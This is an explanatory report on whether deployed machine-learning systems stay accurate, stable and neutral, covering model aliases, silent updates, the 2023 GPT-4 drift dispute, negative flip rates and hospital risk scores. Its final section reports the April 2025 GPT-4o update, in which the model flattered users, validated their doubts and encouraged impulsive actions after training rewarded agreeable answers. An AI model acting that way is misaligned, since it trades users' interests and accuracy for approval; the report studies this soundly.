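# Whether deployed machine learning systems stay accurate, stable and neutral over time

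## What a deployed system consists of, and what accurate, stable and neutral mean

Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and hospital tools that estimate which patients are about to become seriously ill. Developers test such a system before release, and people then use it for months or years, often assuming that the test results still hold.

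That combines four assumptions. The test must have measured the right thing. The system in use must still be the one the developers tested, the conditions must still resemble those of the test, and the system must not work badly for any group of people, even if its average performance is good. Any one of these can fail while the rest hold, so it helps to know what a system consists of and which parts can change.

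### How developers train and test a language model

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an immense collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes to improve the model's predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

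The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further. They give it example answers to imitate, and they have human raters judge its own answers. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer the raters preferred more likely, though raters do not always prefer the correct answer.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing this later training as a detachable filter over a neutral core. Feedback training changes the same weights that encode the knowledge learned in the first stage, so an update intended to improve a model's manner can also alter its skills. The model was never neutral, because the original text already carried its own norms, omissions and sampling biases.

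Developers alternate between this training and testing until the results meet their specification. Much of the testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. After release the weights stay fixed, so a conversation does not change them, although the developer may keep the record and use it in later training.

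### One request through a chatbot

The model is only one part of what people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, so the interface and the configuration are outside the model. In this report, "deployed system" means everything that helps to produce an output, including the model.

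Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether it is safe to take two medicines together. Before the model receives the question, the product's software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on the assistant's identity, tools, format and rules for refusing. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 such prompts from 62 vendors, found that leaked prompts contain mostly operational detail and little language about values or refusals.

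The provider can rewrite a system prompt without changing the model's weights. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sends one at the start of every conversation in its apps and updates it periodically, according to its *System prompts*. The updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Two people can therefore use the same model at the same time under different instructions.

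Next the software adds the conversation so far. It may also add passages from the web or from stored memory, which consists of notes the assistant saved about the user in earlier conversations. The user changes this part of the input with every message, while the provider decides what the software retrieves and what it leaves out. All of this has to fit into the context window, the text that the model can take into account when it produces its next output. On FreshQA, a test of factual questions that Lin cites, retrieved text improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent over the same model without it.

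The assembled text then goes to the model, sometimes through a router that chooses among several models. The model returns probabilities for the next word fragment, a sampling step picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Sampling usually involves chance, so an unchanged system can give two different answers to the same question. One answer in March and a different one in June are therefore weak evidence that the system has changed. Testers need many answers to the same questions to establish behavioural drift, which is a change over time in how a system answers the same inputs.

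Filters may check the text entering or leaving the model. In the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Lin uses as a case study, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics. Some of the censorship is also in the model's weights, but these are public, and outside groups have modified them to produce versions that answer questions on those topics.

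A deployed system also includes serving software, the programs that run the model on the provider's machines. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives two examples of changes to this software in 2026. On February 3 the company announced that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40 per cent faster with its weights unchanged. On March 13 it fixed a small bug in the component that converts images into input for GPT-5.4, and told customers that some image tasks might improve. The model kept its name both times. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that changes to the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour even when the weights are the same.

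### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. A developer who tests a product under an alias may be running a different model a month later. Anthropic's *Models overview*, from 2025, said that aliases usually moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended specific snapshots for products in use.

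The form of a model's name is a poor guide to whether the model behind it is fixed. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but is a fixed snapshot, because the company changed its naming scheme between the two. OpenAI updated its alias chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, twice in May 2026 and again in June and August. It also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on May 28, 2026 without changing its name.

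OpenAI announced those changes. A silent update is one that alters behaviour without public disclosure, and Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, include undisclosed changes to a safety classifier or router, even if the model's weights have not changed. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine had versioned names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently stood for. DeepSeek's name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the seven companies that also ran a chatbot, none disclosed which dated snapshot was serving it. Developers can therefore often choose a fixed snapshot, while chatbot users generally cannot find out which one they are using. One person did the scoring and a co-author later checked the evidence, so the finer rankings deserve some caution, but the finding that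 none of the seven disclosed their chatbot's snapshot is less likely to be a result of how one person scored.

### One patient record through a hospital risk score

A hospital risk score has fewer parts. The hospital's software collects items from a patient's electronic record, such as age, heart rate, laboratory results and diagnosis codes. A model combines them, using weights learned from past patients, into a number for the patient's risk of some event. If the number passes a threshold, the software sends an alert, and a nurse or doctor decides how to respond.

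The vendor controls the weights, and the hospital can often set the threshold. Much of what matters lies outside the model. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, lists changes that can make current patient data differ from the data behind an algorithm, including new blood tests, new treatments, wearable monitors, the move from paper to electronic records and an ageing population. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that updates a screening procedure and so reduces the laboratory values its model relies on.

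Distant events can also change the data a model receives. New diagnosis codes came into use during the coronavirus pandemic, and models trained on the older codes performed worse from 2020 onwards, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*. The guide also lists lost data connections as a hazard. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians divide these shifts into formal types according to what has changed.

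### Accuracy on 100 patients

Imagine that such a score runs on 100 patients, of whom 10 later become seriously ill.

| | Became seriously ill | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| No alert | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Accuracy, in its everyday statistical sense, is the share of all cases that the score got right: 8 + 81 out of 100, or 89 per cent. This figure can mislead badly. A score that never sent an alert would be right about 90 patients and so reach 90 per cent, while missing everyone who fell ill. Medical researchers therefore prefer narrower measures, which Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, define. On the table above they come out as follows:

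- Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who triggered an alert: 8 of 10, or 80 per cent.
- Specificity is the share of the other patients who triggered none: 81 of 90, or 90 per cent.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right: 8 of 17, or 47 per cent.

Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Monaghan and colleagues give the example of PSA density, a measure that helps doctors decide which men need a biopsy for prostate cancer. Raising the cutoff from 0.08 to 0.15 lowered the test's sensitivity from 98 to 72 per cent and raised its specificity from 16 to 57 per cent. A hospital that adjusts its alert threshold makes a similar trade-off, and the vendor's published figures then no longer describe the system the hospital is running.

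Positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. Where half the population has the condition, 82 per cent of positive results are correct, but where one person in twenty has it, only 19 per cent are. The same score could therefore be useful on a ward full of very sick people but produce mostly false alarms on a general ward. Monaghan and colleagues concede that sensitivity and specificity can also vary with the population in practice, although textbooks treat them as fixed properties of a test.

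Chatbot answers rarely fit into a table of this kind because they are free text. Testers usually report the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly, or ask people to rate the answers. Either way, the figure is specific to the questions, instructions and settings used in that test.

### Stable and neutral

People who make measuring instruments have long distinguished accuracy from stability. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines both terms in its international vocabulary. Accuracy is how closely a measured value agrees with the true value (*2.13 measurement accuracy*). An instrument is stable if its measuring properties remain constant over time (*4.19 stability of a measuring instrument*).

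A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is stable but inaccurate. Averaging repeated weighings won't remove the error, but an owner who knows about it can subtract two kilograms from each reading. She can't use a fixed correction if the scale is right on Monday and three kilograms out on Friday.

If a person gains weight and the reading goes up, the scale has not drifted, because JCGM's *4.21 instrumental drift* excludes changes in the quantity being measured. The scale is still just as accurate, but a risk score may not be, because it infers illness from patterns in old records. When those patterns change, it can become less accurate even though it still gives the same output for the same input. Conversely, a chatbot whose answers improve has drifted, and software that another company built around the old answers may stop working.

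Neutral is the hardest of the three words to define. As a working definition, a system is neutral if it does not systematically treat groups of people differently without justification. The scale that adds two kilograms for everyone is neutral in this sense. It would not be if it added two kilograms only for women, even if that error stayed constant.

The word "unjustified" is necessary because some differences belong in the output. If older patients fall ill more often, a risk score ought to rate them higher. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, separates the desired bias a system needs for its purpose from unwanted bias. People disagree about which differences are justified, and there are several competing definitions of fairness. An overall accuracy figure is little help in finding differences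 between groups, because 89 per cent could mean 95 per cent for one half of the patients and 83 per cent for the other.

### How the three properties fail

A provider can replace the model, either openly or by pointing an alias at a new snapshot, and everyone who calls the model by that name then gets different behaviour. The provider can also leave the weights alone and change the system prompt, a filter, the router or the serving software, which looks much the same from outside as replacing the model.

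A conversation can also grow long enough to affect the model's answers, even if the deployed system stays the same. The model produces its hundredth answer from a far longer text than its first, and an instruction from the opening message may no longer fit in the context window or may have less effect. In other cases the model stays the same but the world changes, as it did with the new diagnosis codes.

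Encoded bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups, learned from its data or from the target it was trained to predict. It may have been present since the first day of use, in which case comparing this month's outputs with last year's will not reveal it, because both contain the same bias. Finding it requires comparing groups with each other, or comparing the outputs with what the system was supposed to predict.

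Precautions against one kind of failure can make another more likely. A hospital that keeps a fixed version of a model avoids unannounced replacements, but it also keeps any bias the model learned, and the model's training records grow older every year. Retraining on recent records solves the problem of age but produces a new model, to which the old test results do not apply.

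## GPT-4 between March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many regular users of GPT-4 were convinced that it was getting worse. OpenAI denied that it had degraded the model, and the users' evidence was mostly their own impressions. In July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* and appeared to confirm the decline. Their most quoted result depended on an unsuitable test, which they later replaced. Critics argued that GPT-4's behavior had changed but that it had not lost an ability.

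### Two snapshots and eight tasks

OpenAI's API offered March and June 2023 snapshots of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues sent the same questions to all four. They used the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to a low 0.1.

Each task had its own main measure. The table gives the results from the revised paper, in per cent.

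| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct | 84.0 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 76.2 |
| Counting happy numbers (500 questions) | Correct | 83.6 → 35.2 | 30.6 → 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 |
| Opinion polls (1,506 questions) | Answered | 97.6 → 22.1 | Up 2 points |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia passages | Exact match | 1.2 → 37.8 | Down almost 9 points |
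| Programming problems (50) | Output runs and passes the tests | 52.0 → 10.0 | 22.0 → 2.0 |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6 → 82.4 | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | Up about 2 points | Up about 2 points |

The two models often changed in opposite directions, and some of the falls were improvements. GPT-4 answered 21 per cent of the sensitive questions in March and 5 per cent in June, which is an improvement because a model is not supposed to answer them. When the questions were combined with a popular jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, the share it answered fell from 78 to 31 per cent.

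GPT-4's largest gain, from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent on the Wikipedia task, may be partly due to better formatting. A separate program read the model's output and required a particular format. The March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form the program could not read, which counted as a failure.

Chen and colleagues also recorded response length in characters and answer mismatch for every task. Answer mismatch is the share of questions on which the two versions gave different final answers, regardless of how the reasoning was worded.

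### The missing reasoning steps

The prompts for both mathematical tasks included an instruction to think step by step before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It often helps because the steps a model writes become part of its input, giving it intermediate results that it would lack if it answered at once.

Asked whether 17077 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 found the number's square root, listed the smaller primes that might divide it and concluded correctly that it was prime. The June version gave only the answer "No". Across the whole prime task the average response shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9, about the length of the word "No" in square brackets. On happy numbers it went from 2,163.5 characters to 10.0. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10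 gives 1.)

Chen and colleagues then asked the same questions without the instruction to reason. GPT-4's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| | Without the instruction | With it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, March | 59.6 | 84.0 | 24.4 |
| Primes, June | 51.0 | 51.1 | 0.1 |
| Happy numbers, March | 27.0 | 83.6 | 56.6 |
| Happy numbers, June | 32.0 | 35.2 | 3.2 |

Without the instruction, the two versions perform similarly, and the June version scores 5 points higher on happy numbers. Nearly all of the decline occurs because the instruction no longer has much effect.

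GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The March version tended to answer "No" before reasoning, and its reasoning sometimes reached the opposite conclusion, but the scoring counted the first answer. The June version usually reasoned first. The instruction to think step by step lowered its accuracy on primes by 0.9 points in March and raised it by 15.8 points in June.

### A test made only of primes

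In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on the prime-number test fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, a much larger drop than in the later version. A summary of *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* on the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy still gives the original result. Journalists took the paper as evidence of general decline, as in Popular Science's *ChatGPT's accuracy has gotten worse, study shows*.

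In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model's score therefore depended only on how often it answered "prime". Two models that cannot test for primes would score 97.6 and 2.4 per cent if they guessed "prime" that often, whatever the number.

| Correct answers | Mostly guesses "prime" | Mostly guesses "composite" |
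|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 488 (97.6%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| 500 composites | 12 (2.4%) | 488 (97.6%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |

Replacing the first model with the second sharply lowers accuracy on the primes and sharply raises it on the composites, but leaves it unchanged on the balanced set. An all-prime test measures how often a model answers "prime" rather than whether it can distinguish primes from composites.

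Narayanan and Kapoor then tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. They concluded that all four models were "equally awful" at the task and that only the default answer had changed.

Chen and colleagues' revised paper tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and reported that accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The June result fits the guessing account almost perfectly, because the model was right about 499 of the composites and only 12 of the primes, the same 2.4 per cent of primes as before. Guessing does not explain the March result, because it would produce about 500 correct answers and the model gave 840. If the March version still recognised 97.6 per cent of the primes, it must also have been right about some 352 of the 500 composites.

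That seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that the same snapshot labelled nearly every composite as prime. The results probably differ because the two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not take a shortcut such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are easy to identify. Of these 16,907 composites, 11,401 (67 per cent) end in 5 or an even digit, and only 906 (about 5 per cent) would have passed Narayanan and Kapoor's filter.

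A rule based only on the last digit could classify numbers ending in 5 or an even digit as composite and all others as prime. On a set like Chen and colleagues', it would correctly classify all 500 primes and about 337 of the composites, or 84 per cent. On Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, it would score zero. The March version of GPT-4 came close to both results. This does not prove that it relied on the last digit, but the revised test cannot distinguish a model that does from one that works out whether a number is prime.

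The two sides also interpreted the model's written reasoning differently. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the March version often listed the possible divisors and then ruled them all out without doing any division. Chen and colleagues examined eight responses, judged the logic mostly sound and found seven of the conclusions correct. However, one of the errors they published fits their critics' interpretation better, because GPT-4 gave 4323 divided by 3 as 1441 with a remainder, when there is no remainder.

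The prime test gives little reason to think GPT-4 lost an ability to recognise primes, because there is little evidence that it ever had one. The happy-number result is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues added that task after the critique, and because it asks for a count, a model is less likely to score well by always giving the same answer. The June version mostly answered that there was one happy number, whatever the range, and scored 35.2 per cent. A different fixed answer is unlikely to explain the March version's 83.6 per cent. Under the same prompt, the June version no longer did the working that produced the March answers.

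Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do under a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does under a given one. Models acquire most of their capabilities in pre-training, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers never repeat this stage for a given model. Developers do fine-tune models regularly afterwards, which is cheap and can bring out a capability or suppress it. On this view, the June version of GPT-4 could probably still count happy numbers if a different prompt got it to write out the steps.

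That is plausible, but it is inferred from how developers build models. Chen and colleagues compared one prompt with and without one instruction, so their results cannot show what other prompts would have produced. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so it can damage a skill as well as hide it. The evidence from 2023 shows that GPT-4's behaviour changed greatly, but not whether its capability did.

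Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction between a change in behavior and a loss of ability offered limited comfort to people who had built something on GPT-4. A product that depends on a carefully tuned prompt can break even if the model's abilities are intact. At the time, OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months, so developers could postpone the problem but not avoid it.

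### Code that would not run

The programming result was disputed in a similar way. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and asked for only the code. They submitted each response unedited to the site's automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52 to 10 per cent for GPT-4 and from 22 to 2 per cent for GPT-3.5.

The main reason was that the June versions enclosed their code in formatting marks. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but the judge cannot run a file that contains them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had not evaluated whether the code itself was correct, and so had marked the newer model down for formatting meant to help users.

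The revised paper reports the scores again with the text surrounding the code removed. GPT-4 improved from 52 to 70 per cent, and GPT-3.5 from 46 to 48. GPT-4 solved nine more of the 50 problems, some of which could be luck, but there is no sign of a collapse in programming ability.

Chen and colleagues still count the formatting as a failure, because the prompt asked for code only. That is reasonable when another program runs the output automatically, since a few stray characters stop the code from working. Someone copying code from a chat window would hardly notice them. The 10 per cent figure is therefore a fair measure of how that kind of software would have performed without changes, but a poor one of how well GPT-4 could program.

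The same caution applies to the broader claim that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. In one test the model had to answer yes or no inside square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5 to 0.5 per cent. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer. Other failures were more substantial. When told not to apologise or call itself an AI model, GPT-4 complied 74 per cent of the time in March and 19 per cent in June.

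### Right answers that become wrong

Individual answers can also change more than average accuracy does. On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, yet 27.9 per cent of its answers changed. GPT-4 lost 4.2 points and changed 12.2 per cent of its answers. These two figures imply that GPT-4 went from right to wrong on between 4.2 and 8.2 per cent of the questions, partly offset by others on which it went from wrong to right.

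Researchers at Amazon had already given such losses a name. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of all cases:

NFR = (cases where the old model is right and the new one is wrong) / N

Suppose two versions of a model each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly.

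| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both versions score 90 per cent, so comparing averages shows no change. But the new version gets 60 answers wrong that the old one got right, a negative flip rate of 6 per cent. Answer mismatch is at least 12 per cent, because it also counts the 60 corrections, and is higher if the versions gave different wrong answers to any of the 40 questions they both got wrong. A company that had checked the old version's answers and built on them would care mostly about the 60 new errors.

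This happens even when nobody tries to change anything. Yan and colleagues describe two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3 per cent accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the images. If the first classifier is right and the second wrong on half of those images, replacing the first with the second gives a negative flip rate of about 5.2 per cent.

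Newer language models also get some questions wrong that their predecessors got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. In five such pairs, the older model solved between 121 and 296 of the basic programming problems in MBPP, and the newer model failed on 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu tried several ways of predicting which answers would change from right to wrong, and none worked best across all tasks and updates. They calculate the rate of such changes as a share of the old model's correct answers rather than of all questions. This would turn the 6 per cent in the example into 6.7 (60 out of 900), so rates from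 different papers are not always comparable.

Chance can also produce flips. In *Accuracy and reliability of Manus, ChatGPT, and Claude in case-based dental diagnosis*, researchers put the same 117 questions to ChatGPT twice. It was right both times on 79, went from right to wrong on 8 and from wrong to right on 11. That is a negative flip rate of 6.8 per cent in a test of the model's consistency. Sheng and Lu removed the element of chance by making their models always choose the most likely next word fragment.

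Chen and colleagues measured how often a single version of a hosted chatbot gave different answers to the same opinion poll questions, which provides a baseline for judging changes between versions. GPT-3.5 changed 27 per cent of its answers between March and June, while two runs of the same version differed on 2.8 per cent of answers for March and 7.0 per cent for June. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this the closest published counterpart to a null test, in which a researcher compares a model with itself and should find no difference. Most of the later studies do not include a comparable baseline.

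### Repeated tests since 2023

Chen and colleagues compared two named snapshots of GPT-4, so they could with some confidence attribute the differences they found to an update, though they could not tell what OpenAI had changed. Researchers who test a chatbot on two dates usually know less about whether an update caused the differences they find.

Results vary between studies. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT daily and monthly on 21 benchmarks and found shifts that were mostly below 5 per cent, according to Chen and colleagues. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, GPT-4's accuracy on 191 multiple-choice questions for British medical students rose from 88.0 per cent in June 2023 to 93.7 per cent in December 2024. According to Health Imaging's *Experts highlight 'significant concerns' with fluctuating accuracy of popular large language models*, radiology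 researchers gave several models the same exam questions every month from November 2023 to January 2024. GPT-4's accuracy fell by around 8 per cent, while the models became more consistent in their answers.

Different products can also change in different directions. *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* describes a test of three chatbots on the same 88 questions in 2025 and 2026. ChatGPT and DeepSeek improved, while Perplexity declined on some scores. The researchers could not separate changes in the models from changes in how the products search for and select sources. Performance may not change noticeably over shorter periods. *AI in respiratory care* reports no trend in any of six chatbots that were asked the same questions on seven days.

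Some studies compare different models. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) put 61 questions to ChatGPT-4o in December 2024 and to ChatGPT-5.6 in August 2026, keeping only the first response to each question. The share of fully accurate answers rose from 86.9 to 93.4 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such a study can show whether a newer product is better, but it gives little evidence about whether a model under one name stays the same.

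The same limit applies to work by Mesut Cicek at Washington State University, though it is more informative about consistency. Cicek's team asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers was true. Accuracy was 76.5 per cent in 2024 and 80 per cent in 2025, according to SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times the answers kept changing*, but the team had switched from ChatGPT-3.5 to ChatGPT-5 mini. The share of hypotheses it judged correctly all ten times rose from 66.3 to 72.9 per cent, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*. In 2025 it still labelled only 16.4 per cent of the false hypotheses as false. Because it tended to answer that a hypothesis was true, its overall score depends heavily on how many of the hypotheses were true, much as GPT-4's had depended on the share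 of primes.

*Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (Wiese, 2026, PLOS One) has the most careful design in this group. Wiese fixed the analysis plan in advance and gave the same 240 prompts to three hosted models every week for ten weeks. Human raters scored answers from 0 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. One model stayed stable, another improved steadily, and the third declined. A statistical test for sudden shifts placed the start of the decline in week 6, and by week 7 the third model's scores had fallen by 0.85 standard deviations, a large drop.

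Ten weekly measurements make a brief fluke much less likely than a single before-and-after comparison would. But Wiese describes the models only by type in the article, so a reader cannot match the decline to any announcement by a provider. In the introduction, Wiese attributes this kind of drift to unannounced updates, but concedes in the discussion that the study cannot determine the cause. The results still support the claim that a hosted model can get worse within weeks.

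### A dated snapshot of GPT-4o

If updates are the main cause, the performance of a dated snapshot should remain stable. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested this on the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. They sent it one physics problem about batteries and bulbs, ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025. Its performance showed no upward or downward trend over 6,930 responses through OpenAI's own API.

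Tschisgale and Wulff reported daily and weekly rhythms, which accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the averaged scores. They suggest that the provider may take shortcuts when its servers are busy, though they did not test this. The rhythms are doubtful because chance alone could explain nearly all of the variation. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.082 by chance (0.26 divided by the square root of 10). The published figures imply that the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.083.

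In June 2026, Liu (2026) made a stronger claim about the same snapshot in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. Another model answered questions using various strategies, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers, and the software then used the winning strategies more often. Liu measured how far preferences learned on one type of task carried over to another. In May the effect was strong in all eight runs, averaging 1.18 on a scale where 0 means none, but in June it was exactly zero in all eight. The model's name had not changed, and Liu concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation.

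The zeros have other possible explanations. Liu had reached GPT-4o through a reseller's service, and the reseller could have changed something or sent the requests to a different model. An exact zero in every run is also suspicious, because the procedure involves chance and even a very different judge should leave small differences. A fault that stopped the software from updating its preferences would produce that result. When Liu repeated the test on June 27 through another service, still under the same snapshot name, the strong effect returned. Liu calls this repeat an official API replication in one part of the paper and writes in another that nobody attempted one. OpenAI may have made an update and then reversed it, but a fault in the reseller's service or in Liu's own software explains the zeros at least as well.

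## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outside researchers who find that a hosted model has changed can rarely tell why, but in one case the provider explained. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, then described how it had trained and tested the model and why it had gone ahead with the release despite some internal doubts.

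### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

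Flattery was only part of the problem. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned improvements in saving memories and solving scientific problems, along with "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. It did not mention that OpenAI had changed what the training rewarded. The company later conceded that its notes had contained too little information.

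### How reward signals combine

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. For each update, the company repeated the later stages of training, ending with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

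Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles, and the model produces two answers. One points out that candle sales would not cover the rent, and the other praises the user's courage. Each answer gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for being correct and one for being liked. The total reward is 0.8 × correct + *v* × liked, where *v* is the weight on being liked.

| Answer | Correct | Liked | Reward, *v* = 0.2 | Reward, *v* = 0.5 | Reward, *v* = 0.8 |
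|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.12 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once *v* exceeds 0.64. The weight on correctness stays at 0.8, but its share of the total weight falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Testing changes separately can miss this problem. If two proposed changes each add 0.3 to *v*, the candid answer still wins with either change alone but loses when both are made.

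OpenAI has not published its weights, but its explanation has the same form. The update combined several changes, including changes to how feedback and memory were used and the addition of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that stored memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

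The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. It is also unclear whether using the data this way was new. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not done so before (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). But OpenAI's first explanation described such feedback as an ordinary part of training, so the new part may have been the separate reward signal.

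### Why the review did not stop it

Before release, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results of these offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, discouraged it. OpenAI's research on related problems such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

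Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no tester explicitly identified sycophancy.

The safety tests, which could block a release, mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A model that tells a well-meaning user that a bad business plan is brilliant would probably pass them. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It used red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and tests for catastrophic misuse mostly on frontier models and risky new products.

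The last stage was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small group of users the new version and compared the results with those for the old one. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new model. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

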